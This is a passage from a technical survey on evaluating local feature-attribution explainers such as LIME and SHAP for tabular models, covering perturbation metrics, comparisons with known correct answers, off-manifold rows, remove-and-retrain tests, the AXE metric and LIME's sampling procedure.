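The conflict disappears if we remove the redundancy and count each form of security separately, as in the score $0.1 + 0.3x_1 + 0.3x_2 + 0.2x_3$. Feature ablation and Shapley values then both return (0.3, 0.3, 0.2). Removing any group of features lowers the score by exactly the sum of their attributions, whichever features remain, so this vector gets the best possible result on every removal metric in this section, at every $k$ and every group size. The metrics can disagree only when the effect of one feature depends on the values of others, which is common in the models that people need explainers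 for.

Shanklin and colleagues show that the problem can arise without an exact duplicate like the guarantor. They construct a model with four on/off features, where switching a feature on never lowers the score, and compare three explanations of the row with all four on. The infidelity test removes one feature at a time, and the other two metrics use $k = 2$. The results below are scaled so that the row's score is 1.

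| Attribution vector | Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.60, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05) | 1 and 2 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| (0.10, 0.20, 0.15, 0.05) | 2 and 3 | 0.064 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| (0.10, 0.05, 0.20, 0.15) | 3 and 4 | 0.070 | 0.70 | 0.95 |

Each explanation comes first on one metric. The first vector matches the effects of removing single features perfectly, but its top two features alone produce a score of only 0.05. The third vector does worst on infidelity because removing only feature 3 lowers the score by just 0.10 and removing only feature 4 lowers it by just 0.05, though removing both lowers it by 0.95.

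## Comparing an explanation with a known correct answer

Perturbation metrics can rank explanations, but they can't show that one is wrong. If removing a top-ranked feature barely changes the model's score, the explainer may have picked the wrong feature, or the model may be unreliable on the altered row. *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It* (Akhavan Rahnama, 2023) calls this uncertainty the *blame problem*. Researchers can avoid it by testing explainers where the correct importances are already known, so that any mismatch is the explainer's error. This comparison needs no altered rows. Researchers can also use known importances to check other metrics, by deliberately corrupting a correct explanation and seeing whether the metric scores it lower.

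### Two sources of known answers

Some models are simple enough to read. Logistic regression multiplies each feature by a coefficient, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

$$\log\frac{s(x)}{1-s(x)} = w_0 + \sum_i w_i x_i$$

The left-hand side is called the *log-odds*. Lundberg and Lee observe that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself. An evaluator can therefore run LIME or SHAP on a logistic regression as if it were a black box and compare the result with the model's own coefficients, which serve as the correct answer.

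The other source is synthetic data. A researcher invents a rule, uses it to label artificial rows, trains a classifier on them and expects explanations to recover the rule. This works with any kind of model, but the model may not have learned the rule. *OpenXAI* (Agarwal, Ley and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with four features, in which the labels depend only on A and B, but C and D are correlated with them. A model could use C and D instead and still be accurate, and an explanation that correctly named C and D would be marked wrong.

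Agarwal and colleagues designed their generator, SynthGauss, to prevent a mismatch between the planted rule and what a model learns. It makes the features independent and places the rows in well-separated clusters, each with its own randomly chosen set of influential features. They prove that the most accurate possible model on such data follows the planted rule. Training seldom produces that model, and *XAI-Units* (2025) objects that nothing guarantees a match for imperfect ones. It recommends pairing synthetic data with models whose weights researchers set by hand. Akhavan Rahnama shows a mismatch on data of this kind. A neural network uses one feature to separate a cluster from its neighbour, even though the planted answer gives that feature no importance in the cluster.

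### Six agreement metrics

Krishna and colleagues devised six metrics to measure how much two explainers agree, based on what data scientists said they look for. Agarwal and colleagues used these metrics to compare an explainer with the known correct answer instead of with another explainer. Suppose a logistic regression for loans has the coefficients in the table below, and an explainer returns the numbers in the last column.

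| Feature | Known answer (rank) | Explanation (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| Debt | −0.8 (1) | +0.6 (1) |
| Income | +0.5 (2) | +0.3 (3) |
| Savings | +0.4 (3) | +0.5 (2) |
| Age | +0.1 (4) | +0.2 (4) |

Four of the metrics look only at the top-$k$ features. With $T_k(e)$ for the top features of the explanation and $T_k(e^*)$ for those of the known answer, feature agreement is

$$\text{FA}_k = \frac{|T_k(e) \cap T_k(e^*)|}{k}$$

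The other three also divide by $k$, but count a shared feature only if it meets a further condition.

| Metric | Which features count | $k=2$ | $k=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | In both top-$k$ lists | 1/2 | 1 |
| Rank agreement | In both, at the same position | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Sign agreement | In both, with the same sign | 0 | 2/3 |
| Signed rank agreement | In both, with the same position and sign | 0 | 0 |

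The remaining two compare the order of all the features, or of a set that the user chooses. *Rank correlation* is Spearman's coefficient. With $d_i$ the difference between a feature's two ranks and $M$ the number of features, it equals

$$\text{RC} = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{M(M^2-1)}$$

Income and savings have swapped places, so the squared differences sum to 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. *Pairwise rank agreement* is the share of feature pairs that appear in the same order in both lists, here five of six, or 0.83.

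This explanation scores well on both order metrics, although it gives the most important feature the wrong sign, so an applicant reading it would think that debt helped. One of Krishna and colleagues' interviewees described the same kind of conflict over bankruptcy in a loan denial, and would trust the model only if bankruptcy had counted towards the denial. Sign agreement therefore matters more to an applicant than rank correlation. Feature agreement becomes useless as $k$ grows, because it is always 1 once $k$ includes every column.

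All six ignore the sizes of the importances, as Krishna and colleagues' interviewees did. Akhavan Rahnama also prefers rank correlation for tabular data, since readers usually see features as a sorted list. But many irrelevant columns can lower the correlation, because their order among themselves is arbitrary.

### Which numbers count as correct

Even for a logistic regression, researchers disagree about what the correct answer is. In a model with coefficients (0.7, 0.3), feature 1 ranks first by coefficient. But for a row with values (0.2, 1.0), feature 2 ranks first by contribution to the log-odds, because it adds 0.3 × 1.0 = 0.30 while feature 1 adds only 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14.

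Agarwal and colleagues use the coefficients as the correct answer. *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (Akhavan Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues, 2021) uses the coefficient times the input. *AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, 2026), a benchmark built on planted rules, subtracts the column's mean from each input and then drops the sign. If the means in the example are (1.0, 0.8), feature 1 ranks first again.

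| Known answer | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Ranked first | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient | 0.70 | 0.30 | Feature 1 | Agarwal and colleagues |
| Coefficient × input | 0.14 | 0.30 | Feature 2 | Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues |
| Coefficient × (input − mean) | −0.56 | 0.06 | Feature 1 | Katakam |

The case for using a linear model's coefficients as the correct answer rests on a principle in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022). A linear explanation can reproduce a linear model exactly, so a good explainer should do so. The coefficients describe the model on every row, but they depend on the features' units. Recording income in dollars instead of thousands of dollars makes its coefficient a thousand times smaller without changing any prediction. *Impact of Accuracy on Model Interpretations* (2020) therefore treats the size of a coefficient as importance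 only when the features have been scaled.

Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues argue that coefficients describe the model as a whole, and that an explanation of one prediction must also depend on the row's feature values. Their example is a logistic regression with two binary features and equal coefficients of 0.422. For the row (1, 0), the first feature adds 0.422 to the log-odds and the second adds nothing. They extend the idea to naive Bayes, where a feature's contribution is the logarithm of how many times more likely its value is in one class than in the other.

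Multiplying by the raw input removes the dependence on units, but it fixes the baseline at zero, so the result depends on where zero lies. In the (1, 0) example, the second feature gets no importance only because its value equals that baseline. With a baseline at the mean of 0.5, the feature's absence lowers the log-odds by 0.211.

The choice largely decides which explainers do well. Agarwal and colleagues tested explainers of logistic regressions on HELOC, a table of home-loan applications with 23 features, and on Adult Income, with 13. These are the rank correlations with the coefficients, averaged over 1,000 rows of each table:

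| Explainer | HELOC | Adult Income |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| LIME | 0.946 | 0.876 |
| SHAP | 0.291 | 0.319 |
| Gradient × input | 0.291 | 0.215 |
| Random numbers | 0.002 | 0.003 |

The gradient of a logistic regression is its coefficient vector times a single positive number, so no explainer can beat gradients on this test. SHAP measures contributions relative to a baseline, which is a different quantity, and on HELOC it scores the same as gradient × input. Its rank agreement there is 0.029, lower than the 0.046 for random numbers. These results are poor evidence that SHAP misdescribes the models, because Shapley values are by definition different from coefficients.

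LIME's lead shrinks when the correct answer is defined as the coefficient times the input. For logistic regression on 20 tables, Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues found average rank correlations of 0.50 for LIME and 0.40 for SHAP. Local permutation importance, which averages the change in the output when a feature takes values from other rows, did best with 0.55. SHAP ranged from 0.90 on one table to −0.30 on another. SHAP's low correlations are surprising because the numerical columns had means of zero, and for such columns the Shapley values of a linear model, measured from the average row, equal the coefficient times the input. The shortfall probably comes from on/off columns, whose means are not zero, or from approximations in the software.

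The score can also depend on how the data are scaled. When Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues rescaled the columns by their minimum and maximum instead, LIME's average score fell from 0.50 to 0.15 while SHAP's stayed at 0.40, although the models' accuracy hardly changed. Evaluators who report this score therefore need to state both the formula for the correct answer and how they scaled the data.

### Differences that the metrics miss

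Rawal and colleagues object that comparison with a fixed answer hides differences that explanations should reveal. Suppose two models make similar predictions, one with coefficients (0.7, 0.3) and the other with (0.5, 0.3). Feature 1 counts 2.3 times as much as feature 2 in the first model and 1.7 times as much in the second. But the six metrics use only order and sign, so any explanation with two positive numbers and the larger one first, such as (0.9, 0.1) or (0.51, 0.49), gets a perfect score for both models.

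This is a fault of the metrics more than of the known answer. The Euclidean distance between the two coefficient vectors is 0.2, so a distance-based metric would distinguish them, but it would also penalise explainers that report importances on another scale. Cosine similarity ignores overall scale but hardly separates the vectors, with a value of 0.99. The problem is also less common in tables with more features. Two positive coefficients can have only two orders, so models with two features will share an order more often than models with twenty.

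Rawal and colleagues also object that using the same correct answer for every row rewards global explanations over local ones. An explainer that ignored the row and always returned the model's coefficients would get a perfect score. Those coefficients are a defensible explanation of a logistic regression, because an extra unit of income shifts the log-odds equally for everyone. But that score is a bad reason to choose the same explainer for a neural network, where the effect of income may differ between applicants.

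Using the coefficient times the input as the correct answer deals with this second complaint. In both models, feature 1 ranks first on the row (1.0, 1.0) and feature 2 ranks first on (0.2, 1.0), so no constant explanation can be correct on every row. The first complaint is only partly dealt with. For rows with positive values, feature 1 ranks first in the first model when its value is more than 0.43 times that of feature 2, and in the second model when it is more than 0.6 times. The metrics can separate the models when the ratio is between these two thresholds. For example, on (0.5, 1.0) the correct answers are (0.35, 0.30) for the first model and (0.25, 0.30) for the second. On all other rows with positive values, the same explanations still score well for both models.

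The objection applies more strongly to planted rules, because they give the same answer for every model trained on the data, regardless of what each model learned. AXE, the alternative from Rawal and colleagues, doesn't need a known answer. It tests whether an explanation's top features predict the model's output on real data.

### From simple models to neural networks and boosted trees

Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues defend testing explainers on logistic regression, which rarely needs an explainer, as a sanity check. They argue that an explainer that fails on a simple model is unlikely to succeed on a complex one, though success on the simple model is much weaker evidence. The argument from failure holds only if the explainer is meant to estimate the quantity used as the correct answer, and SHAP is not meant to estimate the coefficients it was compared with.

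A theorem by Han and colleagues shows why an explainer's success on a linear classifier may not carry over to other classifiers. They treat each explainer as fitting a linear model to the classifier over some neighbourhood of the row, such as the rows produced by changing its features slightly or removing them entirely. However well an explanation fits one neighbourhood, there is another where its error is at least as large as the worst error of the best possible linear model. For a linear classifier that error is zero, so one explanation can be right in every neighbourhood, and there are none of the interactions that caused the reversals on the credit model.

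Katakam's benchmark plants three kinds of rule in tables with 20 features, trains a neural network on each, and compares the explanation for each row with the known correct answer. For the two nonlinear rules, that answer is the rule's gradient times the input. The "interactions" rule multiplies pairs of features.

| Planted rule | LIME, rank correlation | SHAP, rank correlation | LIME, share given to irrelevant features |
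|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.17 |
| Nonlinear, few features | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.62 |
| Interactions | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.63 |

LIME beats SHAP on the linear rule but loses on the other two, so anyone testing only the linear rule would have chosen the wrong explainer for the others. On the interactions, LIME gives 63% of the importance to the 14 irrelevant features, close to the 70% they would get if it were spread evenly over all 20. *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?* (2023) found the same tendency for every explainer it tested, with errors growing as the number of features and interactions increased.

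The networks may have caused some of the fall in the explainers' scores. Katakam scores only rows that the network classified correctly, but a network can classify a row correctly without following the planted rule. The networks reached 100% accuracy on training labels that contained deliberate noise, so they had memorised some of it and may have used the irrelevant columns. Katakam's own explainer also had the best overall results. It is a modified form of gradient × input, which resembles the formula for the correct answer.

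Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, avoid the mismatch by taking the correct answer from the trained network. Their table has three features, each with values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. They lower one feature by one step and record how much the network's score falls. The altered row is still an ordinary row of the table, and the method needs no baseline. Gradients reached 0.98, Kernel SHAP 0.60 and LIME 0.56 on a similarity measure with a maximum of 1.

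But the fall in the score over a step of 0.01 is almost exactly the gradient times 0.01, so the test favours gradients, much as the comparison with coefficients does. Kernel SHAP and LIME replaced features with zero, a far larger change. The benchmark therefore shows that they poorly describe how this network responds to tiny input changes, but it doesn't show how well they describe the effect of removing a feature. The method also doesn't suit boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees and, like single trees, often don't respond to tiny changes.

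*Explanations Go Linear* (2025) tests explanations of boosted trees against planted importances that are the same on every row, in the ratio 4 to 2 to 1. LIME scored 0.993 for correctness on a rule that adds up separate sine curves and 0.000 on one with interactions, while SHAP scored 0.22 and 0.32. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues used the same sine rule, and LIME came last in their benchmark. The two benchmarks differ in their models, similarity scores and definitions of the correct answer. Because *Explanations Go Linear* uses the same correct answer for every row, its near-perfect score for LIME is open to Rawal and colleagues' complaint about rewarding global explanations.

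## Testing whether important features predict the model's output on real data

A known correct answer is available only for simple models and planted rules. Metrics that change feature values and measure the effect on the output work on any classifier, but many of the rows they create could not exist. If an evaluator replaces the values in one column without regard to the others, the table may contain retired children or people who finished high school before they were born, as Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*. Such rows are *off-manifold*, meaning that their combination of values hardly ever occurs in real data. A metric that relies on them may record behaviour that the model never shows in use. Some researchers therefore keep the real rows unchanged and test whether the features that an explanation ranks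 highly can predict the model's output.

### How models behave on impossible rows

In some tables, almost any change to a single column produces an impossible row. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) gives the example of a third column that is the product of the first two. Changing any one value in the row (2, 3, 6) breaks this rule. Replacing the first value with 0, for instance, gives (0, 3, 6). The training data contained no such rows, so the model's score on them may have little to do with its behavior on real rows.

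Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2021), in *Unrestricted permutation forces extrapolation*, make the fullest case against such rows. They criticize permutation importance, which shuffles one column among the rows and measures how much the model's errors grow. Permutation importance describes a whole table rather than one prediction, but it creates the same kind of rows as perturbation metrics do. When columns are correlated, shuffling one of them makes the model extrapolate to regions with little or no data, and the correlated columns can then look far more important than they are.

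The first version of the paper, *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019), shows how this happens using a simulated table in which the outcome is $x_1$ plus noise, and $x_2$ is strongly correlated with $x_1$ but has no effect of its own. Random forests, which average many decision trees, track $x_1$ well where there is data. Elsewhere, some trees base their output on $x_1$ and others on $x_2$, so shuffling makes $x_2$ seem to matter. Neural networks have a different problem, as a hundred networks trained on this kind of data gave similar outputs near the real rows but increasingly different ones further away.

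### The case for using odd rows anyway

The forest in that simulation really does respond to $x_2$ in the empty regions. Why should an explanation of the forest leave this out?

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend changing inputs independently of each other. They distinguish an applicant's true features from the numbers the model receives. For example, entering 30 as the age of a 60-year-old applicant changes the model's input but not the applicant's age. Any resulting change in the output is an effect of that input, regardless of how age and income are related in the real world.

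Their argument was about SHAP, which has to fill in values for the features it removes. It can draw them from the whole table, regardless of the values of the features it keeps, or only from rows that resemble the applicant on those features. Janzing and colleagues favour the whole table, because drawing only from similar rows can give importance to a feature that the model doesn't use.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that each version suits a different purpose, and test both versions on two problems. In one, a logistic regression predicted loan defaults. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and reset up to ten of them to the average. The predicted risk fell much further when they ranked features with the version that ignores correlations. This was almost guaranteed, because for a linear model, a feature's Shapley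 value in this version is exactly how much the log-odds change when the feature is reset.

The other problem used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients. Chen and colleagues simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of the genes, and trained a model that tends to use one gene from each correlated group. The conditional version recovered more of the 40 because it also gives credit to correlated genes that the model didn't use. This would suit a biologist looking for genes to test, but not a rejected loan applicant, and Chen and colleagues think that most uses of explainers are like the applicant's.

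The reply from Janzing and colleagues is convincing when the goal is to find which inputs a particular model uses. It is less helpful when the model's output on unrealistic rows is an accident of training. If two networks give every real applicant the same score but differ on unrealistic rows, such as retired children, a metric that uses those rows can rank the same explanations differently for each network.

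### Drawing realistic replacement values

One remedy is *conditional sampling*, which replaces a value only with values that plausibly occur alongside the rest of the row. For an applicant aged 25, a new figure for years of employment might be 2 or 5 but not 40. This requires a second model that predicts one column from the others. Another remedy is to remove or shuffle a column and train a new classifier. Hooker, Mentch and Zhou therefore state in their paper's title that variable importance "requires at least one more model".

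*Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* found that, in hourly bike-rental data with 14 features, temperature ranked high when its values were shuffled without retraining the model, but low when a new model was trained after the shuffling.

Borgonovo and colleagues offer a recent recipe for conditional sampling:

1. Convert every column to a bell-curve scale, keeping the order of its values.
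2. Predict the chosen column from the others, and record the error for each row.
3. Shuffle these errors among the rows and add them back to the predictions.
4. Convert the results to the original units.

The new values always stay within the column's range. Borgonovo and colleagues also prove that the new rows follow the same distribution as the real ones if the converted columns are jointly normal. Real tables, especially those with categorical columns, may not meet this condition.

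Conditional sampling works poorly when two columns are nearly identical. The only realistic replacement for a value in one of them is almost the same value, so the output barely changes, whichever column the model reads. In *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023) make the related criticism that Shapley values that avoid unrealistic rows depend too much on the distribution of the data.

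### Removing features and retraining

If a model fails on altered rows because they are unfamiliar, training on such rows should help. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) uses this idea in a test called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". (The first author is Sara Hooker, not the Giles Hooker who wrote the permutation paper.) ROAR overwrites the top-ranked features of every training and test row with an average value, trains a new model on the altered training rows, and measures its accuracy on the altered test rows. A larger drop in accuracy indicates a better explainer.

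In their image experiments, overwriting a random 90% of each picture cut a classifier's accuracy from 76.68% to 0.5%. A classifier retrained on such pictures reached 63.53%, so most of the drop came from the pictures being unfamiliar to the original model, not from lost information. They found the same effect in an artificial table with 16 columns, only four of them informative. When they removed the columns in the worst possible order, uninformative ones first, the original model's accuracy soon fell, which made a useless ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy held until all 12 uninformative columns were gone.

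But retraining produces a different model from the one the explainer described. If the original model relied on income and the evaluator removes it, the new model can learn to rely on salary grade instead. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not drop until the evaluator has removed every redundant feature.

Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, prove that a better ROAR result does not necessarily reflect more knowledge of the model. In their example, the label equals the first of two columns, and the second is an independent coin toss. A procedure that always ranks the first column highest, without consulting the model, gets the best possible result even if the model relies on the coin toss. In their experiments on images, blurring the explanations improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons.

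A retrained model can also learn the answer from the pattern of overwritten values, as *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) describes. For instance, suppose an explainer names income for defaulters and age for everyone else, and each named value is replaced with that feature's average. The model can then identify defaulters by an income that exactly equals the average.

ROAR therefore tests the data as much as the model. It also doesn't suit explanations of single predictions. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) makes this point after trying ROAR on tabular data, where the curves for Kernel SHAP and integrated gradients were almost straight lines.

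### AXE step by step

An evaluator can avoid both odd rows and retraining by comparing the model's predictions on real rows. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, do this with a measure they call sufficiency, which differs from DeYoung and colleagues' metric of the same name. Suppose the explanation for a rejected applicant is "income below 20,000 and two missed payments". Sufficiency is then the share of applicants fitting this description whom the model also rejects. The result depends on who applies, so Dasgupta and colleagues recommend measuring it again whenever the population changes.

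This works for explanations that are rules. An attribution vector is harder, because it doesn't specify which other applicants it covers. Rawal and colleagues solve this in AXE, short for "ground-truth Agnostic eXplanation Evaluation", by using the rows with similar values in the top-ranked columns. To score an explainer, AXE does the following for each row:

1. Take the explanation's top-$n$ features.
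2. Ignore all the other columns of the table.
3. Find the $k$ rows that are closest to this row on the remaining columns.
4. Combine the model's predictions for those neighbours into a predicted class.
5. Check whether it matches the model's own prediction for the row.

The score is the share of rows on which the two match. With $v$ rows, $m(x_i)$ the class that the model predicts for row $i$, and $\hat{y}_i$ the class that its neighbours suggest,

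$$\text{AXE}_n^k = \frac{1}{v}\sum_{i=1}^{v}\mathbb{1}\bigl[\hat{y}_i = m(x_i)\bigr]$$

The neighbours predict the model's output, not the true label, so an explanation of a bad model can still score well. Each row gets its own nearest-neighbour model because the top features may differ between rows. An evaluator who doesn't want to fix $n$ can average the score over all values of $n$, although all explanations get the same score when every column is included.

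Rawal and colleagues applied AXE to the diabetes patient whose four explanations conflicted. With $n = 4$ and $k = 5$, SHAP scored 1.0, integrated gradients 0.8, LIME 0.6 and gradients 0.4. SHAP's lead over integrated gradients is slight, because with five neighbours a gap of 0.2 is a difference of one patient. AXE also ignores signs, so these scores can't be used to tell whether the patient's BMI counted for or against the diagnosis.

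### Three principles, and the results against PGI and PGU

The case for AXE rests partly on three principles for judging a metric:

- **Local contextualization:** the metric should not always prefer the same explanation when the row changes.
- **Model relativism:** it should not always prefer the same explanation when the model changes.
- **On-manifold evaluation:** its score for an explanation should stay the same if the model's output changes only on off-manifold rows.

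Comparing explanations with a fixed correct answer can violate the first two principles, as Rawal and colleagues argued when they objected to using coefficients. PGI adds noise to the important features and PGU to the unimportant ones. Both metrics satisfy the first two principles but violate the third, on-manifold evaluation. AXE satisfies all three, but anyone who accepts the reply from Janzing and colleagues will reject the third principle and so will not see meeting it as an advantage.

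Rawal and colleagues first compare AXE with PGI on an artificial two-column table with four clusters of 5,000 rows, centred on (2, 2), (−2, 2), (−2, −2) and (2, −2). The model predicts class 1 whenever $x_1$ is above zero and ignores $x_2$. For a row at (2, 2), an explanation with $x_1$ as the important feature gets an AXE score near 1, because the rows with similar $x_1$ are all in class 1. An explanation with $x_2$ as the important feature gets about 0.5, because the rows with similar $x_2$ come equally from both classes. AXE ranked the two explanations correctly for every number of neighbours $k$ up to 10,000.

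PGI was zero for both explanations until the noise was wide enough to move $x_1$ across the boundary, two units away, and noise that wide often produces off-manifold rows. But the example suits AXE unusually well, because the classes are balanced and the columns are unrelated. It also computes PGI from the predicted class, 0 or 1, rather than from a probability, which would have responded to smaller noise.

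The larger comparison covers German Credit, COMPAS, Adult Income and HELOC, with logistic regressions, neural networks and seven explainers, one of which returned random numbers. AXE gave broadly similar results with 1, 3, 5 and 9 neighbours. PGI and PGU ranked the random explainer particularly well, which is a serious weakness on these datasets. On models built to mislead LIME and SHAP, AXE always scored the correct explanation above the misleading ones, while PGI and PGU often failed to.

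### Class imbalance and the choice of neighbours

Rawal and colleagues describe an AXE score near 0.5 as uninformative, which is true only when the model predicts both classes about equally often. If the model approves 95% of applicants, predictions based on the neighbours will nearly always be approval, and an explanation that names a column of random numbers as important will score about 0.95.

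The credit model from the start of this report shows the effect. Suppose it predicts repayment when the score is above 0.5, which is true for everyone with collateral or a guarantor. It then predicts repayment for six of the eight kinds of applicant, or 75% of applicants if all eight kinds are equally common. The table below shows the AXE scores for explanations that name the same column or columns as important for every applicant, using many neighbours and breaking ties at random. Balanced accuracy is the share of the model's predictions recovered in each predicted class, averaged over the two classes.

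| Columns named | AXE score | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Job | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Collateral | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Collateral and guarantor | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Under ordinary accuracy, an explanation that names collateral scores no better than one that names random numbers. Balanced accuracy distinguishes the two, and evaluators can use it instead in AXE. Reporting a random explainer's score would also help.

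Neither measure distinguishes the job from random numbers. A steady job raises the score by 0.2 but never changes the predicted class, and AXE has the neighbours predict the class. Yet for the applicant (1, 1, 1), the job is the only feature whose removal lowers the score. To capture such effects, an evaluator could have the neighbours predict the score instead.

The choice of neighbours also causes problems. Distances depend on units, so income in dollars will dominate age in years unless the evaluator rescales the columns. A very large $k$ includes most of the table and pushes the prediction from every explanation towards the majority class, while a small $k$ makes the score for a single row depend on a few neighbours. The published algorithm doesn't exclude a row from its own neighbours, so with $k = 1$ and no ties, each row would be its own nearest neighbour and every explanation would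 score 1. Anyone implementing AXE should therefore exclude the row itself.

### When one column copies another

Correlated columns are a harder problem than imbalance and scaling, which have technical fixes. Janzing and colleagues argue against the conditional version of SHAP using a table with two binary columns, A and B, which are always equal, with 0 and 1 equally common. The model uses only A, and its score is the value of A. For the row (1, 1), the score is 0.5 above average. Either column is enough to predict the score, so the conditional version splits the credit and gives each column 0.25. The version that ignores correlations gives A 0.5 and B 0.

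The tests of faithfulness divide in a similar way. Suppose one explanation of the row (1, 1) names A and another names B.

| Test | Explanation naming A | Explanation naming B |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in score when the named column becomes 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Change in score when conditional sampling redraws the named column | 0 | 0 |
| ROAR: accuracy after removing the named column and retraining | 100% | 100% |
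| AXE with $n = 1$ | 1 | 1 |

Only the test in the top row identifies the column that the model uses, and it does so with the rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), which never occur in the data. No refinement of AXE could do this using only real rows. A model that used only B would make the same prediction as this one on every real row, so a metric based on those predictions must give each explanation the same score for both models.

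This limits what AXE can do for model relativism. In 2026, Rawal and colleagues restated that principle to say that explanations should reveal differences between models that predict alike but work differently. They claim that AXE can tell models apart when their predictions differ, but the model that reads A and the model that reads B always make the same predictions, so the claim doesn't apply to them.

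Near copies are common, unlike exact ones. If B matched A on 95% of rows, naming B would still score about 0.95. A column that the model doesn't use can even score higher than the columns it does. Suppose the lender's table also has a column, unused by the credit model, that records whether a loan is secured in any way. Naming this column recovers every prediction and scores 1, while naming collateral, which the model uses, scores 0.75. With $n = 1$, AXE would therefore penalise an explainer for correctly leaving out the unused column.

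### "Depends on" or "can be predicted from"

Whether these scores are errors depends on what it means for a model to *use* a feature. If it means that the output depends on the feature, AXE is wrong about B. An engineer who wants to know whether the model will keep working if column B arrives corrupted needs this definition, as does an applicant who finds a typo in one field, because the usual relation between the columns no longer holds in those rows.

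If "uses" means that the feature predicts the output, A and B should get the same score. Rawal and colleagues favour this reading because user studies suggest that explanations are most useful when they help people predict what a model will do. A loan officer predicting the model's decisions about ordinary applicants will be right equally often using either column.

For an auditor, the two meanings can lead to opposite conclusions. Chen and colleagues trained a model on age, income, blood pressure and waist size, but not BMI, to predict death within five years. Conditional Shapley values still gave BMI some importance because it is correlated with the other features. Chen and colleagues note that the same effect could expose a model that relies on a sensitive feature through its correlates. *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold* likewise warns that Shapley values computed off the manifold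 can hide such a dependence. If a lender's model leaves out race but uses postcode, changing the recorded race will never change a decision, even where race predicts the decisions well. But a high AXE score for race would not prove that the model uses postcode as a proxy for race, because the score could be just as high if the model used only income and income differed by race.

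## Diversity of the samples from which local explainers learn

The metrics so far apply to a finished explanation, but an evaluator can also examine the samples used to produce it. LIME and Kernel SHAP learn about a model only from its outputs on altered rows, so their attributions can't reflect any behaviour that those rows don't reveal. Checking the rows takes little extra computation because the explainer has already run the model on each one.

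Suppose a model denies credit to anyone whose debt ratio (debt payments divided by income) is above 0.5, and an applicant has a ratio of 0.6. If an explainer samples only ratios between 0.55 and 0.65, the model denies credit every time, and a surrogate fitted to these outputs gives the debt ratio an importance of 0, even though it is the only feature the model uses.

Sampling from only one side of the boundary is less of a problem when the score changes smoothly, because LIME fits its surrogate to probabilities rather than classes. If the probability of denial rose gradually from 0.73 at a ratio of 0.55 to 0.95 at 0.65, the surrogate would have a slope of about 2.2 even if all its samples were denials. One-sided samples are most misleading for decision trees, whose scores change in steps, and for rows so far from the boundary that the probability hardly changes.

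(Diversity in this sense describes what an explainer learns from. The diversity of the counterfactuals that some explainers return is a separate matter.)

### How tabular LIME draws its samples

Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, set out the default procedure for numerical columns:

1. Split each column at its quartiles into four bins with equal numbers of training rows.
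2. For a new sample, pick one of the four bins at random in each column, independently of the other columns.
3. Draw a value from a bell curve with the mean and spread of the training values in that bin, cut off at the bin's edges.
4. Record only whether each value lies in the same bin as the row being explained, and fit the surrogate to these on/off records.

LIME draws each column of its 5,000 samples separately, so correlations between columns disappear, and a sample can describe a 22-year-old with 30 years of employment. Gruber points out in *LIME and Sampling* that Ribeiro and colleagues originally meant LIME to perturb real rows and so stay close to the data. Gruber had no trouble with the unrealistic samples and attributes this to models that behave smoothly where data are sparse, but the experiments tested stability, not faithfulness.

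Preserving the correlations between columns doesn't make the samples realistic. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, added Gaussian noise to five numerical columns of the Adult Income table. With independent noise, 72.86% of the samples had an impossible value, such as a negative capital gain, and with noise that preserved the correlations, 73.20% did. Most people in the table have neither capital gains nor capital losses, so symmetric noise makes at least one of the two negative about three-quarters of the time, whether or not the noise is correlated. LIME's default sampling avoids this fault by staying inside the bins.

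The default samples are also far from the applicant's row. With 20 columns, a sample shares the applicant's bin in five on average, and only about four samples in a million match in 15 or more. LIME's weights barely correct this, because at the default kernel width a sample in a different bin on every column still gets at least 40% of the weight of a sample that matches on all of them. The default procedure therefore usually covers a wide range of model behaviour, but little of it near the applicant's row.

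Garreau and von Luxburg's analysis also implies that rows whose values fall in the same bins get the same LIME explanation, apart from random variation. If one bin runs from a debt ratio of 0.45 to 0.70, for example, an applicant at 0.48 whom the model approves gets the same attributions for "deny" as an otherwise identical applicant at 0.6 whom it denies.

### Alignment, diversity and locality

Ademi, Noppel and Wressnegger (2026), in *POMELO*, define three properties of a good *sampler*, the part of an explainer that produces the altered inputs:

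- **Distribution alignment:** if the original input is realistic, the samples should be realistic too.
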